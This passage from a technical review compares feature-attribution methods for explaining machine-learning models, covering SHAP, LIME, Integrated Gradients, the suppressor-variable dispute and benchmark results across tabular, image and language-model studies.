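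SHAP's near-zero errors follow largely from its definition. Within each group, exact marginal Shapley values sum to the group's contribution minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add that average back. For SHAP, the test therefore mostly measures how well KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) establishes a general correspondence between Shapley values and additive models. SHAPR, the fifth method, estimates conditional Shapley values, which move credit between correlated features. Its errors on the Boston data were 0.111 and 0.209.

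LIME's errors also come partly from how the test defines a contribution, so a surrogate could describe the model's local behaviour perfectly and still fail. If a feature $x$ contributes $x^2$ and equals 3, its true contribution is 9. The slope at that point is 6, and the test multiplies LIME's coefficients by the feature values, which here would give 18.

LIME's faithfulness also depends on how it samples. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues compared several versions of LIME on a search-ranking model that adds up the outputs of one small network per feature. They explained documents the model had ranked second or tenth. No version was faithful in every case, and the results depended on the document's rank and the number of samples.

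### The blame problem

An explanation of an opaque model can score badly because the explanation is wrong or because the model behaves unexpectedly. Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this ambiguity the **blame problem**. In one example, LIME highlights a bird's body, but the network still recognises a bird after the evaluator covers the body. LIME would score badly on a removal test, although the network's response to the damaged image may be at fault.

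The example assumes that LIME was right to highlight the body. The network might instead have recognised the bird from the branch it sat on, in which case the removal test caught a real error. The score alone is not enough to tell which happened.

According to Rahnama, the problem affects every common kind of test except white-box checks:

- **Removal tests** depend on the model's predictions for altered inputs or, with retraining, on a different model.
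- **Planted features** in synthetic data show what a model should have learned, but the trained model may have learned something else.
- **Scrambling the weights** assumes that the scrambled model works differently, although networks can sometimes extract useful information even from random labels.
- **Human tests** may ask people to predict the model's output from an explanation. They may fail because they know too little about the task.

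White-box checks take the right answer from the trained model itself, so it reflects what the model uses. Tests with planted features can partly achieve this if the model can predict well only by using those features. In the XOR task that Chen and colleagues used for L2X, the label depends on the product of two features and neither is informative alone. A network that predicts the label well must use both, so an explanation that omits one is wrong. But the network's accuracy doesn't show how much credit each feature should get.

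Even for a fully transparent model, the evaluator has to choose which attributions to use as the answer key. Rahnama trained a logistic regression on data generated from $2x_0 - x_1$ and compared the keys that different evaluation methods would use. One key is the slopes of the formula that generated the data, and another is the model's weights. Each of these stays the same for every input. Two other keys, the products of weights and feature values and the effects of replacing each feature with its average, vary from input to input. A poor score can therefore also result from the choice of key, as in the test of Shapley values against $w_i x_i$.

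### Features that cancel noise

The sharpest dispute over the right answer concerns **suppressor variables**, features that carry no information about the label but help a model remove noise from other features. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better by subtracting the part of blood pressure that is due to age.

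The two-feature model in the discussion of ROAR worked the same way, and Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) use its formula in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. For blood pressure, let $s$ be the part of the reading related to the disease and $d$ the part due to age, with the two independent:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad \hat{s} = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

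Take a patient with $s = 2$ and $d = 5$, measured from the average patient, and suppose that $s$ and $d$ have equal variance:

| | $x_1$ (blood pressure) | $x_2$ (age effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 7 | 5 |
| Weight in the model | 1 | −1 |
| Contribution to the score of 2 | 7 | −5 |
| Correlation with the signal $s$ | 0.71 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give 7 and −5 with the average patient as the reference. Haufe and colleagues call the −5 an error because they require any feature with nonzero importance to be statistically associated with the label (the **statistical association property**). A doctor who sees age highlighted might conclude that age predicts the disease, or reject a good model because it seems to rely on an irrelevant fact.

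The uninformative feature can even get the larger weight in magnitude. In another of their examples, $x_1$ contains the label plus noise, and $x_2$ contains only noise correlated with the noise in $x_1$. The best linear model has the weight ratio $w_2/w_1 = -c\,s_1/s_2$, where $c$ is the correlation between the two noise terms and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01.

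Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that removing the suppressor in these examples lowers the model's accuracy. A method that assigns importance to the suppressor therefore looks faithful in a removal test, even though Haufe and colleagues consider that attribution a mistake.

One can reply that the method is faithful. Rahnama argues that a local explanation must be true to the model, not to the process that generated the data. If a clerk enters an age effect of 1 instead of 5, the score rises from 2 to 6. An attribution of zero for $x_2$ would hide this change.

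Haufe and colleagues define the right answer by the feature's relation to the label, while their opponents define it by the entry's effect on the score. If the patient were older, $x_1$ and $x_2$ would rise together and the score would stay the same, but changing only the entry for $x_2$ changes the score. If faithfulness means accurately describing the model's behaviour, −5 is correct.

Haufe and colleagues accept that a "correct explanation" can mean several things. They say that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses, including suppressors. They object to using the same numbers for other purposes. For example, an auditor might find that a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute and conclude that it discriminates, when the model was using the attribute to remove its influence from another feature.

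The property proposed by Haufe and colleagues is too strict if applied to one feature at a time. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a case where two features are informative through their interaction, though neither is informative alone. The same happens in the XOR task, where the property would rule out credit for both features that determine the label. Haufe and colleagues themselves list finding unknown interactions between genes as a purpose of explanations.

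### Correcting for suppressors

Gjølbye and colleagues try to satisfy both sides with **PatternLocal**. It fits a local surrogate with a method such as LIME, then measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output $\tilde y$ among nearby training records:

$$a_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_i, \tilde{y})}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde{y})}$$

They use the surrogate's output instead of the true label so that the result still describes the model. Without distance weights, the blood-pressure model gets $a = (1, 0)$, so the suppressor gets zero attribution.

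However, the correction depends on the kernel width. Gjølbye and colleagues prove that the suppressor gets zero in a related example, but their proof uses the covariances of the unweighted data. Distance weights change those covariances. If $s$ and $d$ are normally distributed with variance 1 and the weights are $e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$, the suppressor's credit relative to that of $x_1$ is

$$\frac{a_2}{a_1} = -\frac{2}{2+\sigma^2}$$

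This ratio is −0.02 at a kernel width of 10, −0.67 at a width of 1 and −0.995 at a width of 0.1. A narrow kernel makes the features nearly uncorrelated among the weighted records, so PatternLocal returns almost the same ratio as the surrogate's coefficients. It removes suppressors only when the neighbourhood is wide enough to show how the features vary together.

PatternLocal did better than other methods on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of images with small geometric shapes against a noisy background, where the pixels of the shapes count as the right answer. If a network uses background pixels to cancel noise, an explanation that correctly highlights them loses points. The right answer is also based on how the images were made, not on what the network learned, so a low score could be the fault of either the explanation or the network.

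The same dispute applies to white-box checks. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, argue that linear models and GAMs give false importance to suppressors. On that view, an explainer that reproduces $w_i x_i$ perfectly also gives suppressors false importance.

Image features may also get credit for being visually prominent, a reason that neither side defends. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to test what drives importance scores, and conclude that prominence does, rather than whether a feature is informative about the task.

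### From simple models to large ones

Rahnama and colleagues present white-box checks as a way to reject bad methods early, because a method that can't explain a logistic regression is unlikely to explain a large network. This reasoning holds only if the method and the answer key use the same reference and measure the same quantity. Otherwise, LIME's slopes and SHAP's averages can both fail the test even when they describe the model correctly.

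Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. On any additive model without interactions, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values all give $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$ for the same fixed reference $x'$. All three pass, so the test can't show which is better, although they disagree once features interact, as in the loan example.

Carmichael and Scheirer note that typical networks have more interactions than the models they tested, and that those interactions involve more features. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) points out that a model with non-additive parts has no unique additive explanation, so the test may have no single right answer if it is extended to such models.

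In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) compare explanations of a random forest's prediction for a two-year-old boy travelling second class on the Titanic. The forest predicted a 0.96 probability that he would survive. LIME attributed −0.16 to his age and +0.41 to his sex, while SHAP attributed +0.41 to his age and −0.09 to his sex. A third method, Break Down, which adds features one at a time, attributed −0.07 to second class when it added class before age and +0.48 when it added age first, because the effect of being a child on the forest's prediction depends on ticket class.

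## Which methods come out ahead in comparisons?

Large benchmarks run many attribution methods through the same tests on the same models. No method has come first in all of them, and the winner often depends on how the test alters the input.

### Benchmarks from 2022 and 2024

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, compared six attribution methods with random numbers on seven real tabular datasets and a synthetic one. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset and explained up to 1,000 predictions per model. One of their metrics is PGI, the change in the prediction when noise disturbs the top-ranked features. For logistic regression, they also compared each explanation with an answer key. These are results for logistic regressions on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, and on the Adult census data:

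| Method | Rank correlation with the key, HELOC | PGI, HELOC (higher is better) | PGI, Adult (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 0.076 | 0.124 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.076 | 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.076 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.95 | 0.076 | **0.126** |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.046 | 0.062 |
| SHAP | 0.29 | 0.045 | 0.062 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.039 | 0.043 |

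On HELOC, SHAP beat random numbers by only a sixth as much as the plain gradient did. This doesn't show that SHAP described the model wrongly, because the comparison was based on slopes. The answer key ranks features by the regression's coefficients, which are its slopes, and adding small noise to the inputs also tests slopes. A SHAP value depends on the slope and on how far the feature is from its average, so a feature with a steep slope gets a small SHAP value if the applicant is close to average on it.

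Integrated Gradients can match a logistic regression's coefficients, and so get its perfect scores, only if the code skips the method's final multiplication. Normally, the method multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the reference. With an all-zeros reference, this would rank the features the same way as gradient × input, which is near the bottom of the table.

Across all the datasets and both kinds of model, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME had the best average PGI.

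*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents a much larger vision benchmark called LATEC. It scored 17 methods with 20 metrics on images, 3D scans and 3D point clouds, using convolutional networks and transformers. Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over references drawn from the training data, performed best. Earlier comparisons had left this method out. The overall result covers more than faithfulness, since six of the metrics measure stability and three measure how concentrated an explanation is.

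Some methods' ranks also depended more on the choice of metric than others. On images, the metrics usually agreed on how to rank KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP. For occlusion, input × gradient, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT, they agreed significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases, so testing those four with one or two metrics could have led to almost any conclusion about them.

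Klein and colleagues also failed to reproduce a result from ROAR, the benchmark that removes pixels and retrains the network. VarGrad beat the plain gradient by a wide margin in ROAR, but in LATEC neither VarGrad nor SmoothGrad substantially improved faithfulness. LATEC's metrics don't retrain the network, and the results may differ because ROAR tends to score smooth maps higher.

The ranking of two methods can also reverse between datasets. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 methods on eight image datasets. They included DeepLIFT, which uses a single reference, and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several references and requires more computation. On ImageNet photographs, DeepSHAP did better for 60 to 80% of images on most metrics, but on MNIST's handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better for most images on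 almost every metric.

### Tabular data in 2026

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation is occlusion for tables, with each feature's average as the reference. They explained logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees, and grouped the results by how accurate the models were. The ranges below run across the ten groups' averages, for cases that all three models classified correctly:

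| Method | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | **0.81 to 0.94** | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.45 |

Feature ablation's lead in the first column is close to circular. Faithfulness Estimate perturbs features and correlates the attributions with the changes in the prediction, and feature ablation computes its attributions in nearly the same way. Pereira and colleagues point this out. Selectivity, which removes features in order of importance, barely separates the methods, whose averages differed by at most about 0.04 within any one group.

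LIME's poor result may come from its settings. Pereira and colleagues gave it 200 samples per explanation, although the datasets had 93 features on average, and set the kernel width to 0.1. At that width, a sample half a unit away from the original has almost no weight, so the regression may have had very little data. The researchers also suspect the kernel width. LIME's low sensitivity would fit this, since a regression with almost no data can still be stable. The study has no random control, so it's unclear whether LIME's near-zero scores are better than chance.

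Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, included random attributions. A Rashomon set is a group of different models that predict about equally well. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models of California house prices and 27 of wine quality, all tree ensembles. They shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount and compared the sizes of the resulting changes in prediction with the sizes of the attributions.

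| | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with measured effects | 0.63 | **0.71** | 0.29 | **0.31** |
| Top feature had no larger effect than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Top two attributions out of proportion to their effects | 51% | **33%** | 70% | 69% |

Random attributions had a rank correlation of about 0, so both methods did better than chance on both datasets. But the agreement on wine was less than half as strong as on the other dataset. Spieker and colleagues attribute this to the wine data's 11 correlated chemical measurements, which make the features harder to rank.

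That explanation is plausible, but two datasets aren't enough to establish it. The wine data also has more features and far fewer records than the house-price data (1,599 against 20,640), and was used with a different mix of models. The house-price data has correlated features too, since latitude and longitude are strongly correlated across California. A cleaner test would use synthetic data in which only the correlation changes.

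The last row matters to anyone who reads attributions as quantities. Even on house prices, where the rankings were fairly good, the ratio of SHAP's two largest attributions was wrong about half the time.

### References and paths in image explanations

Kavak and Wachinger tested 15 methods with nine metrics on photographs of everyday objects, pets and flowers, using a convolutional network and a transformer. They wanted to know why some recent variants of Integrated Gradients beat the original. These variants use a generative model to choose both the reference and a curved path from it to the image, so either change could explain the improvement.

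One experiment isolated the effect of path shape by straightening the paths while keeping the same endpoints. With one generative model, the straight paths did significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. With another, they did better in 10 and worse in 13, with no detectable difference in the rest. Curved paths therefore brought no consistent benefit. Swapping the references between images, which breaks any link between an image and its own reference, improved deletion scores in all 12 settings.

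Their own method, Expected Gaussian IG, drops the generative model. It runs Integrated Gradients along straight lines from 16 images of random noise and averages the results. It came first on seven of the nine metrics, including four of the five that measure faithfulness. These are three of those five, averaged over the datasets and networks:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) |
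|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gaussian IG, 16 noise images | **0.090** | **0.458** | **0.207** |
| Expected Gaussian IG, 1 noise image | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 |
| Best generative path method | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 |
| Input × gradient | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.067 |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.006 |

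Some of the lead over Expected Gradients comes from extra computation. The winning version takes 1,600 gradient steps per image, while most of the other methods nominally take 100. With a single noise image and 100 steps, the method beats Expected Gradients on three of the five faithfulness metrics and loses on two.

The test also puts the black reference at a disadvantage. Kavak and Wachinger fill removed pixels with the dataset's average colour, which is close to the average of the noise images but far from black, so Integrated Gradients with a black reference explains a different comparison from the one the test makes. This mismatch can't fully explain the results, because Expected Gradients uses real photographs as references, and their average is the fill colour.

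The main comparison has no random control, but it does check whether a map changes when the class being explained changes. Guided Backprop highlighted objects regardless of the network's output. Its maps for two classes had a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical, and its faithfulness correlation was zero, yet its brightest pixel fell on the labelled object 84% of the time.

### Training an explainer on the insertion curve

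Most attribution methods start from an idea of what importance means, and researchers check their deletion and insertion scores afterwards. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) introduces **Ra-NEM** (Ranking Neural Explanation Mask), which instead trains a network to produce rankings that maximize the area under the insertion curve.

If $T_k$ is the set of the first $k$ features in a ranking and $s(x_{T_k})$ is the model score with only those features kept, the area is

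$$\text{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} s(x_{T_k})$$

Each term in the sum scores a rationale of a different length. The highest-scoring sets of each size may be nested, so that the best set of two features contains the best single feature, the best set of three contains the best two, and so on. In that case, ranking the features in the order they enter these sets maximises every term, and therefore the area. Any other ranking that reaches the same area must also have a best set at every size. So when the best sets are nested, maximising the area under the insertion curve is the same as choosing the best top-$k$ set for every $k$.

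The condition always holds for additive models, but it fails in the loan example, where a short credit history (H) and high utilisation (U) add 4 points only together, a delinquency (D) adds 3 and recent inquiries (Q) add 2.5:

| Features kept | Best set | Score | First features in the Shapley order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 3 | D | 3 |
| 2 | D, Q | 5.5 | D, Q | 5.5 |
| 3 | H, U, D | 7 | D, Q, H | 5.5 |
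| 4 | All | 9.5 | All | 9.5 |

The inquiries are among the best two features but not the best three. No ranking can match both sets, because its top three always include its top two. The Shapley order has the largest area of any ranking here, yet its top three features are not the best three. Møller and colleagues concede that nesting, where each best set contains the smaller ones, is arguably unrealistic for many real models. Ra-NEM still works without nesting, but its ranking is then a compromise between different lengths.

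An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 terms in the sum, far too many to compute at every training step. Because the area is an average over $k$, a few random values of $k$ give an unbiased estimate. Training repeats these steps:

1. The explained classifier processes an image. Its weights stay fixed throughout.
2. A second network reads the classifier's internal representations and outputs an attribution vector $a$, with one value per pixel.
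3. Ra-NEM adds random noise $g$ from a Gumbel distribution to the vector and keeps the $k$ pixels with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing $k$ pixels without replacement, with higher-valued pixels more likely to come up.
4. It replaces all the other pixels with black, a blurred copy of the image or random noise, choosing one of the three at random.
5. The classifier scores the result, and training minimises the loss

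$$\ell = -\,s\bigl(x_{\text{top-}k(a+g)}\bigr)$$

Keeping or replacing a pixel is a binary choice with no useful gradient. Ra-NEM therefore substitutes a smooth threshold around the $k$-th value, but only when calculating the gradient.

L2X also learns to select $k$ features, but only for one fixed $k$, and it scores the selection with a second trained network. That network can learn to infer the prediction from which features were selected, a problem called encoding. Ra-NEM scores the selection with the classifier being explained, so no other network can learn such a code.

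Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. Training took 12 to 16 minutes per classifier on one consumer graphics card. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. ResNet50, ConvNeXt and VGG16 are convolutional networks, and ViT is a transformer. RISE scores pixels by covering random parts of the image, and NEMt is an earlier trained explainer.

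| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | **0.607** | **0.468** | 0.395 | **0.506** | **0.494** |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | **0.532** | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.390 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 | 0.294 |

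Ra-NEM leads on average, but it came fifth of nine methods on VGG16. Møller and colleagues don't count its lead over RISE on ResNet50, or over Integrated Gradients on ViT, among their highly significant differences, so it clearly beat every rival only on ConvNeXt. Five further training runs for ResNet50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602, below the 0.607 in the table but still above RISE.

Speed is a clearer advantage. A trained Ra-NEM took about 0.004 seconds per image, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE.

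### Is Ra-NEM's lead circular?

A method trained on insertion curves should do well on them, so the main result is weak evidence that its explanations are more faithful. Møller and colleagues defend the method with several further results.

When the ConvNeXt test was repeated with three replacement values, Ra-NEM beat RISE and Integrated Gradients with all of them. The margin was wide with black (0.466 against 0.267 for RISE) and smaller with blur (0.261 against 0.198). But Ra-NEM had been trained with all three values, so the test doesn't show how well it handles others.

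A table in the appendix gives better evidence that Ra-NEM's rankings don't depend on having trained with the test's own replacement values. It lists scores for versions trained with only one replacement value. On the usual test, which uses blur for insertion and black for deletion, the version trained only with random noise scored 0.465, and the full version scored 0.468.

Another test differs more from the training. Møller and colleagues blacked out pixels until the classifier's label changed, then recorded the share of the image they had blacked out. A smaller share is better.

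| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | **16.8%** | **21.2%** |
| RISE | 24.2% | 43.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.3% | 53.2% |

Training favors rankings whose top pixels preserve the model's output when kept, but this test measures how much the output changes when those pixels are removed. Doing well in training doesn't guarantee doing well on the test, and in the loan example, the order with the best insertion curve does not have the best deletion curve. Møller and colleagues treat the two curves as equivalent, but their deletion formula keeps the top-ranked features at every step, so it produces the insertion curve in reverse. The usual deletion curve removes those features first.

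This is the strongest evidence that Ra-NEM learned more than its training objective. However, it covers only two other methods and two classifiers on which Ra-NEM had already come first, and it leaves out VGG16, on which Ra-NEM did badly.

Ra-NEM also had the best average stability, and its maps changed almost completely when the researchers scrambled the classifier's weights. Neither result is much evidence of faithfulness. Random numbers also pass the scrambling test, and Ra-NEM's second network takes the classifier's internal representations as input, so scrambling the weights would disrupt its output whether or not its maps were faithful.

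All the favourable evidence on Ra-NEM's faithfulness comes from masking pixels and rerunning the same classifier. That test can't show that those pixels drove the original prediction. Establishing that would require a different test, such as one with images that the classifier can get right only by using known features. Metrics that check the size of attributions wouldn't help, because only the ranking of Ra-NEM's values is meaningful.

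### Language models

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, compared ten methods on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to complete factual statements (Known), supply a word related to an earlier one despite a distracting sentence (LongRA) and continue biographies (WikiBio). The score is the sum of soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness. The results below are logarithms of each method's score divided by that of random attributions, so 0 means no better than random:

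| Method | Known | LongRA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiser | **1.81** | **5.07** | **5.58** |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Attention in the last layer | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

If the logarithms are natural, gradient × input scored 1.8 times as high as random attributions on Known, and occlusion scored 20 times as high on LongRA. The LongRA averages may be unreliable because the published scores for the two Gemma models are identical for eight of the ten methods, which looks like a copying error.

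Noiser, the researchers' own method, adds noise to one token's internal vector at a time and records how far the probability of the output falls. The soft metrics also damage those vectors, so the test closely resembles the method.

Attention's poor scores may be due to soft metrics favouring dense attributions, since attention concentrates on a few words. When Huang and Chan corrected for this on film reviews, attention ranked first on sufficiency.

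Agreement between methods doesn't show which of them is right. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied 116 features inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, rather than its input words. They trained a small network to predict sentiment from these features and explained it with several methods. Attributions from SHAP and two gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but those from SHAP and Integrated Gradients each correlated at only about 0.28 with the measured effect of changing each feature. The low correlations may come partly from comparing two different scores, because the attributions explained the small network's output, while the measured effect was on the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

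### Which orderings recur

| Study | Data | Metric | Best | Worst | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 8 tabular datasets | PGI | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME | SHAP, gradient × input (HELOC and Adult) | Yes, and both were close to it on HELOC |
| Gevaert and colleagues | 8 image datasets | 13 metrics | Varies by dataset | Varies by dataset | Yes, and most methods beat it on small greyscale images |
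| Klein and colleagues | Images, 3D scans, point clouds | 20 metrics | Expected Gradients | Least consistent: occlusion, DeepLIFT, Score-CAM, input × gradient | No random explainer |
| Ghasemi Madani and colleagues | 3 text tasks | Soft sufficiency plus comprehensiveness | Noiser | Attention | Yes, and attention was level with it on Known |
| Pereira and colleagues | 32 tabular datasets | Faithfulness Estimate | Feature ablation | LIME | No |
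| Spieker and colleagues | 2 tabular datasets | Rank correlation with measured effects | LIME, narrowly | SHAP | Yes, and both methods beat it |
| Møller and colleagues | ImageNet | Insertion minus deletion | Ra-NEM | Plain gradient | No |
| Kavak and Wachinger | 3 image datasets | 5 faithfulness metrics | Expected Gaussian IG, on 4 of 5 | Absolute gradient (deletion) | No, but a check with other classes |

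The most consistent finding is that averaging over several references beats using one on photographs. Expected Gradients came first in LATEC and beat Integrated Gradients with a black reference on all five of Kavak and Wachinger's faithfulness metrics. DeepSHAP also beat DeepLIFT on ImageNet but lost to it on handwritten digits, so the pattern doesn't hold for every kind of image.

Whether LIME or SHAP scores higher depends on the metric. LIME did better when the test shifted features slightly or added noise, as in OpenXAI and the Rashomon study. KernelSHAP did better in the comparison by Pereira and colleagues, although LIME's narrow kernel may explain that result. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if LIME's coefficients act like slopes and SHAP values measure differences from a reference.

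Whether RISE or Integrated Gradients does better depends on the model. RISE was far ahead on ResNet50 and VGG16, while Integrated Gradients was ahead on ViT. On ConvNeXt, the ranking also depended on the replacement value. Integrated Gradients led when the test used blur for insertion and black for deletion, but RISE led whenever insertion and deletion used the same value.

Plain gradients also rank differently from one comparison to another. They matched the best methods on logistic regressions, whose slopes keep the same proportions at every input, but had the lowest average of the nine methods in the Ra-NEM comparison on deep image networks.

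For three of the winners in the table, Noiser, Ra-NEM and Expected Gaussian IG, the results come from the papers that introduced the methods. Each method's developers chose the competing methods, settings and metrics, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Gevaert and colleagues conclude that developers should compare methods on their own data, starting with a small pilot. In their ImageNet example, they scored 64 images with every metric, dropped the metrics that ranked methods inconsistently from image to image, and kept one from each group that gave nearly the same results. They then compared each method with random attributions, and the best methods with each other. Grad-CAM beat the much slower DeepSHAP on most of the remaining metrics but did much worse on two removal tests, so even on one dataset the choice between them depended on which tests mattered to the developer.
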